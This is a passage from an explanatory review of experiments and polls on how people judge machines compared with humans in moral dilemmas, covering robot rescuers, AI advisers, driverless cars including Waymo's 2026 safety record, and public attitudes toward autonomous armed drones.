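Two further studies varied the robot. People penalised an android for saving the drunks whether or not it could think independently. They penalised a floating drone only when it was described as thinking for itself rather than following its programming. A robot seems to attract more criticism when its appearance or description suggests that it could have chosen otherwise. The interactions in these first three studies were all only just significant, with p-values of about 0.04.

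The Finnish broadcaster Yle reached a much larger sample by putting the robot lifeguard version on its website, where about 19,000 people responded. When the drunks were to blame for the crash, respondents rated saving the fisherman at 6.32 out of 7 and saving the drunks at 2.94. When a motor fault caused the crash, the ratings were 4.93 and 5.10, so guilt mattered far more to people than the number saved. The survey had no human lifeguard for comparison.

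Sundvall and colleagues then ran an experiment with 912 English speakers, who each judged both possible rescues. Sometimes the two motorboaters were drunk, and sometimes the fisherman was. This time people faulted both the human lifeguard and the robot for saving the guilty, so only the small early studies support the idea that humans may save whomever they like. The table shows how much less acceptable people found the robot's choice than the human's, in this experiment and in a Czech replication with 811 people.

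| Choice | English speakers | Czech speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Save one drunk, lose two innocent people | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Save two drunks, lose one innocent person | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.40 |

The second row shows the original finding, which did not reappear among the English speakers. The robot fared worst when it saved the one guilty person and let two innocent people drown, which is the wrong choice whether judged by the number of people saved or by their innocence. In the last experiment, where everyone was equally guilty or equally innocent, people preferred that the robot save the two.

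Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots to stricter standards than humans, especially when the robot makes the worst available choice. That pattern doesn't hold in the case of Andy's ventilator, where the robot lost approval for choosing the option people preferred. Perhaps people penalise a machine for the worst choice in a rescue and for the irreversible choice in a hospital, but nobody seems to have tested both ideas in the same story.

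### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

César Hidalgo and four co-authors ran more than 80 randomised experiments on many kinds of events for their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). Some participants read that a human had done something, and others read that a machine had done it. They then rated, among other things, how harmful, intentional and wrong the act was. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) summarises the general rule the book proposed, which is that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

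Suppose people score an act from 0 to 10 for both intention and harm, then combine the scores to decide how wrong it was. In this invented example, they weight intention at 0.8 and harm at 0.2 when judging humans, and do the reverse for machines.

- An accidental death scores 0 for intention and 10 for harm. The human gets 2 and the machine gets 8.
- A deliberate death scores 10 for harm, and the human also scores 10 for intention, which gives a total of 10. If people see less intention in the machine, say 4, it gets 8.8.

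We should therefore expect people to judge machines much more harshly than humans for accidents, and humans slightly more harshly than machines for deliberate killing. The finding that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash fits the first prediction.

The thesis also implies that making a death a means rather than a side effect should matter more when a human does it, since the same number of people die either way. The evidence is contradictory. Across Zhang and colleagues' first two experiments, blame for the sacrifice rose from 31 points for pulling the switch to 52 for pushing the man when the agent was human, but only from 46 to 54 when it was an AI, as the thesis predicts. But when the same students judged both dilemmas, blame rose by about the same amount, 14 points for the human and 12 for the AI. In the coal mine dilemma, making the death a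 means counted against the robot but not the human, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts.

Outcomes also don't consistently matter more in judgments of machines than of humans. More people thought the repair robot was wrong when four miners died than when one did, as the thesis predicts, but they still blamed it more for diverting the train than for not diverting it. In the earlier missile and nursing experiments, the result affected ratings of the human as well as the machine. In the scenario at sea, people wanted the robot to save one innocent person rather than two drunk people, which counts as judging by outcomes only if a good outcome includes people getting what they deserve.

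Hidalgo's rule could still hold on average across many kinds of events. Dilemmas are a poor test of the half of the rule about accidents, because the agent knows that somebody will probably die whatever happens. But for deliberate choices, the rule predicts too poorly to be a reliable guide to how the public will react to a particular machine.

### Advisers who recommend the sacrifice

People may *expect* machines to be utilitarian without wanting them to be. Myers and Everett tested both the expectation and the preference in four studies with 2,604 people, using human and AI advisers instead of decision-makers. Each adviser either endorsed a sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong.

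Participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than the human's. If this holds in hospitals, a doctor who accepts a program's recommendation could face extra blame. Participants who agreed with the AI were also less confident that they would agree with it next time than those who agreed with a human, which suggests that they saw the agreement as partly a coincidence.

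Utilitarian advice lowered trust in the adviser when the death was a means of saving others. When the death was a side effect, people trusted the utilitarian adviser more, but mostly because they agreed with the advice. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, the adviser who refused to sacrifice anyone was trusted more in both kinds of dilemma.

In a study of expectations about AI, 377 people read about four unidentified advisers and later learned that at least one was an AI. Each adviser had answered three versions of a dilemma about killing one employee to stop a bomb. When asked which adviser was most likely to be the AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended the killing, about twice the share expected from guessing. The most common choice for the human was the adviser who always refused. People trusted that adviser most, more than one who recommended killing to save a thousand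 people but not to save five, so they seem to value firmness as well as good judgement.

In the second study, after adjustment for agreement, recommending a harmful sacrifice reduced trust in the human adviser more than trust in the AI, perhaps because people had expected such advice from the AI. People still trusted the AI less overall, whatever it advised. This suggests that they don't distrust AI because they think it is utilitarian. Because the AI lost less trust for recommending a sacrifice, Myers and Everett suggest that it might be useful for raising options that a human would be embarrassed to mention.

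Other research on advisers is more favourable to machines. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Starr and co-authors in which people found a robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the utilitarian option in a trolley dilemma. Distrust may also have less effect than people think. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which ChatGPT's advice about the footbridge dilemma changed how acceptable people found the sacrifice, and the effect was equal whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or a human.

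### Chatbots that explain themselves

Most of these participants imagined a robot that acts without speaking. Current systems talk, which gives people another way to infer their intentions. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study of chatbots with either a warm or a competent manner. When little was at stake, people took warmth as a sign of good intentions and generally trusted the warm chatbot more. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent one, particularly if it recommended harming one person to save more. So utilitarian advice, which makes an adviser seem less trustworthy, may make a chatbot with a competent manner seem more like a moral agent.

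People can also mistake competence for good character. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett warn against assuming that a more intelligent AI will also be more moral.

The expectation that AI is utilitarian is not very accurate either. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios that researchers had earlier put to Iranian volunteers, including the footbridge dilemma and a choice about removing one's own son from a ventilator to save five patients. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others, depending on the details. Newer models have long since replaced these two, so the particular answers matter less than the fact that they varied.

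Barabadi and colleagues also cite research in which people judged a human's harmful act as more intentional, more wrong and more blameworthy than the same act by an AI. They add that people tend to shift the blame for an AI's wrongdoing to the humans who designed it. None of the experiments with trains, missiles or lifeboats included the designer in the story, so a low blame score for the robot could mean that people blamed nobody or that they blamed someone the researchers hadn't asked about.

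## Driverless cars

A driverless car normally hurts nobody, whereas in the footbridge and coal mine cases somebody dies whatever the machine does. If a driverless car kills someone, the death is a side effect of taking a passenger somewhere, and driverless cars may also prevent deaths that human drivers would have caused. People in several American cities now ride in these cars every day, so we can compare what people say about them with what they do.

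### Saving the most people or saving the passenger

Early research applied the trolley problem to driverless cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans, mostly about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

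When people imagined riding with a family member, they still rated sacrificing the car's passengers to save others as moral on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

Driverless cars pose what economists call a social dilemma. Fewer people die if every car minimises deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that puts its passengers first. A government could require all cars to minimise deaths, but most participants in a study by Bonnefon and colleagues opposed such a rule. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the rule and 21 with it. The researchers warned that the rule could delay the switch to safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

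The research concerned cars that people would buy. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't own it or choose its program, so this part of the dilemma may matter less than it seemed to in 2015, although people can still refuse to ride.

The Moral Machine, a survey website whose results appeared in 2018, asked visitors whom a car should save when a crash was unavoidable. It collected more than 40 million decisions from over two million people, according to *What should AI see?* (2022). The scenarios combined nine possible priorities in millions of ways, which was feasible only because the site went viral. Visitors preferred to save more lives, people over animals, and the young, as Dong, You and Li (2025) recount in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*. One worry is that a car programmed with the majority's preferences could systematically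 discriminate against vulnerable minorities.

### Ordinary driving spreads small risks

Other critics object to the dilemmas themselves. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that engineers misuse philosophers' thought experiments when they test a car's program against them. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists more practical problems. In a real emergency, a car usually has more than two options, its sensor data are uncertain, and no one can know beforehand who will die. For example, the car might swerve as far as it safely can, and a child in the road might still jump clear.

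Goodall prefers to think about risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. He takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car stuck behind a truck calculates whether to move left to see the traffic light. A 0.03% chance of a collision from behind, with a badness of 10,000, adds 3 penalty points. A 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a badness of 100,000, adds 1. Together, the risks of crashing or losing sensor information total 8 points, and the car should move if a better view is worth more than that. If the move would interfere with a planned right turn, the penalty rises by another 50 points.

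These figures are only illustrative, but they give an awkward right turn far more weight than a small chance of killing someone. Somebody has to choose such weights, and that is a moral choice even if no car ever faces a trolley problem. Having a car keep away from a large truck by driving closer to a small car is a similar choice. Over millions of miles, it shifts some risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it.

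Bonnefon and colleagues fairly reply that even very rare dilemmas will occur once millions of driverless cars are on the road. Goodall also thinks extreme cases can expose a bad rule. For example, a car that always minimised harm would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, which seems unfair to the careful rider. Crash dilemmas therefore help reveal what people value, but they are a poor guide to how people will judge a car that brakes late or drives too close to a cyclist. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* describes how some researchers have begun to study such everyday behaviour.

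### Sacrificing a pedestrian or the driver

Dong and colleagues presented crash dilemmas to 523 Chinese participants. An out-of-control car hits a black car from behind, and the black car can't stop before it reaches two pedestrians. For 254 participants, the alternative was to swerve and kill a different pedestrian. For the other 269, it was to swerve off a cliff and kill the driver, Mr. Y. The decision was made by either Mr. Y or an AI driving system described as driving equally well. Participants rated how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide, on a five-point scale, before and after learning the decision.

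When only pedestrians were at risk, the human driver's average rating was 3.52 and the AI's was 2.72, a preference for human drivers like the one Bigman and Gray found in 2018. Participants rated both higher for swerving to save two people than for staying in the lane. Swerving seemed to raise the human's rating more than the AI's, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

The results were stranger when the driver's life was at stake. (The approximate figures in this table are calculated from the published averages.)

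| Decision | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, two pedestrians die | 2.24 | 2.77 | 4.03 | 2.92 |
| Swerve off the cliff, driver dies | about 2.3 | about 2.5 | about 4.0 | about 4.1 |

After the pedestrians died, participants rated the AI and the human almost equally. After the driver died, they rated the human about a point and a half higher. (One sentence in the paper says that saving the driver raised the human's rating, but the averages show that it fell.)

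The human and the AI were not making equivalent choices, so the apparent asymmetry effect is hard to interpret. When Mr. Y swerves, he sacrifices himself, while the AI sacrifices someone else. When he stays in the lane, he saves himself at the expense of two strangers, whereas the AI has no selfish motive. Participants may have been judging courage and selfishness as much as humans and machines. They felt more anger, contempt and disgust when the AI sacrificed the driver than when he sacrificed himself. A fairer comparison would use a human who steers the car remotely and must decide whether its passenger dies.

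Bonnefon and colleagues found that people thought it about equally moral for a human driver or an algorithm to sacrifice the person in the car, but they did not ask people who should make that decision.

### How safe is safe enough?

Anyone considering a driverless taxi has to decide whether it is safe enough, whereas most people will never face a crash dilemma. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than average a driver would have to be before they would ride. Half answered about a driverless car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have.

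Such high demands could lead to more deaths. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that introducing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years.

Shariff and colleagues offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs as well as a human or better. The other is that drivers overrate themselves, so a car that is slightly safer than average seems to them less safe than driving themselves. In one survey, the median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second, the median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of Americans. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more from driverless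 cars.

The researchers then tested whether correcting this overconfidence would make people less demanding. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people think they are better than average, with driving as one of the examples. This lowered participants' ratings of their own safety from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, on average. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but had no detectable effect on their standard for driverless cars. Across the experiment, people wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

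So overconfidence is correlated with high demands but may not cause them. Cautious people may both think well of their own driving and expect a lot from any car. Asking for a margin of safety may also be reasonable, since a claim that a new machine is 10% safer could be wrong.

Another possible reason is a sense of betrayal. Shariff and colleagues describe research in which people awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect the victims. If companies sell driverless cars mainly on safety, each death may seem like a broken promise. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a period that included widely reported deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles.

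### Blame when a human and a machine share control

People also judge a driverless car harshly after a crash that wasn't its fault. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 259 Chinese participants about a supermarket vehicle that swerves to avoid a car changing lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a ten-point scale, blame averaged 6.73 when the vehicle drove itself and 5.24 when a human drove.

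Many cars on sale divide the driving between a human and a machine, and then blame depends on which of them failed:

| Who fails | Who gets more blame |
|---|---|
| Machine alone, in a driverless car | The machine, compared with a human driver in the same crash |
| Machine alone, in a partly automated car | The machine and its maker, compared with a human who fails alone (7.92 against 7.42) |
| Human and machine together | The human |

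The figures in the second row come from an experiment by Liu and Du with 325 Chinese participants, which Chu and colleagues reanalysed. The third row covers cases such as a driver and a car both failing to steer away from a pedestrian. Bonnefon and colleagues say in their 2024 review that nobody yet knows why blame shifts to the human. One possibility is that people see the human as the supervisor, whose job was to catch the machine's mistake.

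Chu and colleagues, like Liu and Du, asked how much to blame the driving system *and its manufacturer*, so some of the extra blame for machines may be directed at the company. Chu and colleagues also point out that the extra blame might be justified, either because people reasonably hold advanced technology to a higher standard or because blame presses companies to improve it.

If these results hold outside experiments, a manufacturer might be blamed less if it keeps a human nominally in charge, even one who can do little in an emergency. Driverless taxis have no such person on board, so their manufacturers could not reduce blame this way.

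### Waymo in late 2026

Alphabet's Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). In September, the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (*Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, Slashdot, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. They cover 271 million miles, and the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

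That is Waymo's own analysis, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that they had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

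The 68% reduction is close to the 66% that the median American in Shariff and colleagues' survey claimed for their own driving. Accidents are counted differently in the two figures, but by this rough comparison Waymo's cars are about as safe as the typical respondent believes they are themselves. The service's popularity is therefore consistent with the surveys, in which people said they would ride in a very safe car.

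This evidence does not establish how often driverless cars cause deaths, because deaths are much rarer than injuries. RAND has estimated that it could take billions of miles of driving to show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

A good average safety record can also hide a specific danger. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three cars had entered a closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway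 rides nationwide* (2026) adds that the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrections that followed similar incidents in May.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them but continued its service on city streets. Regulators evidently don't have to wait for injuries, or for average safety to worsen, before they act on a repeated failure. The people most at risk in those construction zones were workers, who had not chosen to use the service.

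### Riders choose and pedestrians don't

A taxi service can be busy even if only a small part of the population is willing to use it. In one of Shariff and colleagues' surveys, 19 of the 449 people asked about driverless cars would ride in one even if it ranked among the least safe drivers in the country. Only one of the 447 people asked about human drivers would ride with one that unsafe. Many of the half a million rides a week may also be repeat trips by the same enthusiasts, and some riders may care more about price or privacy than about who is driving.

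Other people can view driverless cars much less favourably. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, nearly everyone said it was risky for a car to drive with no human on board.

Pedestrians share the road with driverless cars without choosing to, and they don't get the ride. Passengers and pedestrians can also want opposite things, since the car that people most wanted to buy in 2015 was one that would kill pedestrians to protect its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues argue in their review that other road users should have a say in how the cars distribute risk. Judging by Waymo's figures, the cars may make pedestrians much safer, but people can benefit from something without having accepted it. Some people have objected openly, and Shariff and colleagues mention threats and physical attacks on driverless cars after the fatal Uber crash in 2018.

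Riding in driverless cars may change people's minds. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes about nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable, and sometimes too trusting. But in Dong and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles, and participants still preferred the human to decide. That experience didn't predict whether their rating of the decision-maker dropped once they knew who had died.

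Riders probably liked the idea of driverless cars to begin with, so a good study would survey the same residents, including those who never ride, before and after a service reaches their city. It would also compare them with residents of similar cities that don't have one.

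## Choosing between a piloted and an autonomous armed drone

An autonomous weapon is built to kill, whereas a driverless car kills only when something has gone wrong. The weapon's only side-effect deaths are those of people it hits by mistake. Once activated, it selects its own targets. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radars after launch and dives into any it finds, and nobody can override it once it has found one. A piloted drone also has no one on board, but a person on the ground decides what it hits. Researchers can therefore describe the same strike with either kind of drone and change little except whether a person or the machine chooses the target.

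### Opposing a weapon without an alternative

Most claims about public opinion on autonomous weapons come from polls that did not ask people to compare autonomous drones with piloted ones. The best known are those that Ipsos, a polling company, conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports that 61% of 18,795 adults opposed using these weapons in war and 22% supported it. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% opposed and 21% in support across 28 countries.

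The pollsters explained that, unlike current drones, autonomous weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how people felt about using them in war. They didn't ask the same about current drones, so someone who objects to all missiles and someone who trusts pilots more than programs would both count as opponents of autonomous weapons. The question also opened by mentioning a United Nations review of the weapons' legal and moral implications, which may have suggested to some people that something was wrong with the weapons.

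Dislike of war can't explain all the opposition to fully autonomous weapons. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) found that people in the military, few of whom were presumably pacifists, were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. When Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, some opponents worried about hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant. But the vast majority gave moral and humanitarian reasons, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

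Opponents in the later Ipsos poll picked their reasons from a list. Of these, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. Only opponents answered this question, so the 66% is about 40% of everyone polled.

Polls about regulation have a similar limitation, because people can support limits on a weapon and still want their own side to have it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *New poll three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a survey of 2,200 adults from March 2026, when the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such uses.

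In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes the first experimental reply to Carpenter's poll. He asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without any context. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than other weapons, or that they were not more effective. Without context, most people were opposed, as in Carpenter's poll. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, partly because most people have barely thought about the subject and have no settled opinion.

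Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to consider only short-term military necessity and to ignore matters such as civilian deaths. In her view, this amounted to asking them to switch off their consciences, which matters because campaigners cite public opposition as evidence that the weapons offend the public conscience. Horowitz replied that he was testing how firm the opposition was, so it made sense to try arguments that might weaken it. He acknowledged that none of his participants had read that autonomous weapons were worse than the alternatives, and he expected that reading this would have increased opposition.

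Both had a point. Horowitz showed that people can be persuaded, but not what they would think after hearing both sides. His participants also did not have to choose, as a commander might, between two weapons that could each kill the wrong people.

### A strike on a village

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 American adults to choose between a piloted and an autonomous armed drone. In the scenario, the United States has joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force learns of a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and its commander must decide whether to attack the camp with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Neither drone would endanger the force's own troops, but either could mistake civilians for insurgents.

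The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story:

- no information about how often each drone makes such mistakes
- an equal risk of mistakes for both drones, based on data from previous operations
- an equal risk, and officers who will be held accountable if the strike unlawfully kills civilians
- a modestly higher risk for the piloted drone
- a much higher risk for the piloted drone.

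Participants then said which drone the commander should use. They could answer "neither" at first, but those who did had to choose one of the two.

With no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results mainly as odds ratios, each comparing one version of the story with another. We can turn these into shares by converting the 7% into odds, multiplying by each ratio in turn and converting back:

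1. No information: the odds are 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075.
2. Equal risk: the odds ratio is 2.01, so the odds are 0.075 × 2.01 = 0.151. The share is 0.151 / 1.151, or about 13%.
3. Modestly higher risk for the piloted drone: the odds ratio is 10.24, so the odds are 0.151 × 10.24 = 1.55. The share is 1.55 / 2.55, or about 61%.
4. Much higher risk for the piloted drone: the odds ratio is 1.24, so the odds are 1.55 × 1.24 = 1.92. The share is 1.92 / 2.92, or about 66%.

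These shares are slightly too low because the 7% is rounded. The published group sizes allow a more exact calculation, because only one set of whole numbers fits all the odds ratios. These numbers also reproduce the published p-values.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Participants | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal | 202 | 28 (14%) |
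| Equal, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 204 | 137 (67%) |

The first row suggests that polls can understate how much people prefer a human to choose the target. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 52% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but in this experiment 93% chose the piloted drone when the two drones did not differ in any other way. Some of them presumably wanted no strike at all and chose the piloted drone as the less bad option.

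#### The risk people assumed

People might choose the pilot because they assume the autonomous drone makes more mistakes. To test this, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka showed the version without risk information to 300 other Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentification. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

People who saw a smaller difference in risk between the two drones were more willing to choose the autonomous one. Each percentage-point drop in its estimated risk relative to the piloted drone's went with about 3.6% higher odds of choosing it. Removing the whole 18-point difference should therefore multiply the odds by about 1.9 (1.036^18). In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0. This agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the experimental result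 was only just significant and didn't hold up when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population or left out people who couldn't recall the stated risk.

If the estimate is about right, doubts about accuracy explain only a small part of the preference for a pilot. At equal risk, 86% still chose the piloted drone. In the separate survey, people who thought the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot.

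Some participants' explanations suggest why. Most of those who received no risk information and chose the pilot mentioned mistakes, such as a computer failing to tell civilians from insurgents. But others said that killing should be done "by human hands", or that a human can feel compassion and decide not to fire. These objections still apply when the pilot and the autonomous drone have the same error rate.

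#### Why a small advantage changed so many answers

The forced choice probably explains much of why people who seemed to feel strongly about having a human pilot would give one up for a modest reduction in risk. When the risks are equal, even someone who only slightly prefers a pilot will choose one, so a weak preference shared by nearly everyone looks like overwhelming opposition to the autonomous drone. When the autonomous drone is safer, the same person has to weigh that slight preference against civilian lives.

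Bigman and Gray found almost the same pattern when people had to choose between a computer and a doctor in a case about a child's surgery, but not when people rated the two separately. Nobody seems to have tested the village story with separate ratings. If the same is true of drones, people who read only about an autonomous drone with a good record might still say that no machine should have the job.

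In the last two rows of the table, the autonomous drone's share rose by only five percentage points when its advantage was made much larger, and that increase could easily be chance. About a third of participants still chose the piloted drone even though it was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of them may have believed that a machine should never choose whom to kill. Others may have doubted the figures or missed them, since the main analysis included people who couldn't recall the risk they had read about.

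### Who answers for the civilians

Accountability was a common concern in the Ipsos polls, and philosophers have an argument to support it. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a house full of civilians. The programmer could not have foreseen this situation, and the commander had no control over the drone's choice after launch, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible. The drone can't be responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some conclude that it is enough to make using such weapons in war wrong.

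Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also describe the replies. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar, argues that commanders decide when to launch a weapon and programmers decide how it behaves, so both would be accountable if they disregarded the laws of war. Marcus Schulzke, a political scientist, points out that armies already share responsibility between soldiers, who make their own choices within limits, and their superiors, who set those limits and answer for failing to prevent harm.

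Mentioning officers who would be accountable for mistakes didn't detectably make people more likely to choose the autonomous drone. It should have if people reject these drones because they fear that nobody will answer for mistakes. At equal risk, 14% chose the autonomous drone when accountable officers weren't mentioned and 16% when they were (p = 0.48). The groups were small enough that the true figure with accountable officers could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%, but the researchers also found no effect when they repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 people.

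Most participants in that survey thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability (57%) or moral responsibility (55%) for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous. Yet those who thought so were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, only 8 of the 216 people who read nothing about risk (about 4%) mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice, whereas 53% of opponents ticked "unaccountable" on the Ipsos list. People evidently recognise the concern when someone suggests it, but few think of it themselves.

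This evidence is not enough to dismiss responsibility, for two reasons. First, the officers in the story were accountable for the strike whichever drone carried it out, so mentioning them may have made both options more acceptable without changing the choice between them. Second, the promise doesn't answer the philosophers' objection. If it is unfair to punish an officer for something he could neither foresee nor control, announcing the punishment in advance doesn't make it fair. A better test would describe an officer who had checked how the autonomous drone behaved in villages like this one and could have refused to launch it.

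#### Less blame for the operator

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how far a human or a machine was in control. They studied support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

The more the machine controlled, the less people blamed the operator. That seems fair, since an operator who doesn't choose the target has less to answer for. But it may also lead to a responsibility gap, unless people shift the blame to someone else, such as the commander, the manufacturer or the government. We can't tell whether they do from how much they blame the operator.

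Zwald and colleagues also separated trust in the system's reliability from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. Interpersonal trust fell as the machine took over, but trust in reliability hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the 18-point difference in estimated risk that Rosendorf's team found. Rosendorf's participants may have looked for a difference because they estimated the risk for both drones side by side. The discrepancy could also arise because the questions about reliability were broader than whether a drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

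If people think an autonomous system is reliable but still don't trust it the way they would a person, a better safety record may not be enough to persuade them to accept it. This would help explain why most people chose the piloted drone when both drones were equally accurate.

### Objections that better technology could remove

Some objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning that better technology could remove them. Anyone who opposes the weapons only because they would hit too many civilians should change their mind if the weapons become more accurate than pilots. Other objections, such as the belief that a machine should never decide to kill a human, are non-contingent and would stand however well the machine performed. Objections about responsibility could be of either kind. Someone who only wants victims compensated might accept a law that makes the government pay, but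 someone who wants the right person held responsible might not.

Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed*, argued that opposition to a new weapon may reflect uncertainty about how well it works as much as moral qualms. In the 2026 version of their study, based on two large American surveys, they found both kinds of opposition. Moral conviction was common, but some people's views depended on results, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

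The village experiment gives a rough idea of how the two groups might divide, at least among Americans who must choose a weapon. When the risk was equal, 14% of participants chose the autonomous drone over the pilot, and between 62% and 67% chose it when it was safer. This suggests that about half would switch to the autonomous drone once it was safer, and about a third would choose the pilot in either case. These shares are inferred from comparisons between different people, not from watching anyone switch. Someone who would switch may still have a moral objection, because a person can believe that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill and also that killing more civilians is worse.

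Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also found three beliefs associated with choosing the autonomous drone when the story gave no risk figures: that it was less likely to hit civilians, that it was more likely to complete the mission, and that killing by a computer program was more ethical than killing by a human operator. The analysis included only about 160 people, so it may have missed other beliefs that matter. But the result suggests that people consider ethics and accuracy separately, and that an argument about one may not settle the other.

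#### Terrorists, armies and other countries

Most of these experiments used American participants, and the enemies were often terrorists or insurgents, against whom people may tolerate almost any weapon. The results may therefore not apply to other countries or other enemies. *Mind over Metal*, a follow-up published in 2026 by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

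Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets had similar effects in all four countries. These results make it less likely that the large shift in the village experiment was specific to Americans or to stories about insurgents.

Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Older polls would not have reliably predicted this. In 2018, Ipsos found more support in China than in the United States (32% against 24%) but also more opposition (60% against 52%), because fewer people in China were undecided. The Chinese sample was also more urban and better educated than the country's population, which made the comparison uncertain.

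### From satellite images to killing without a human

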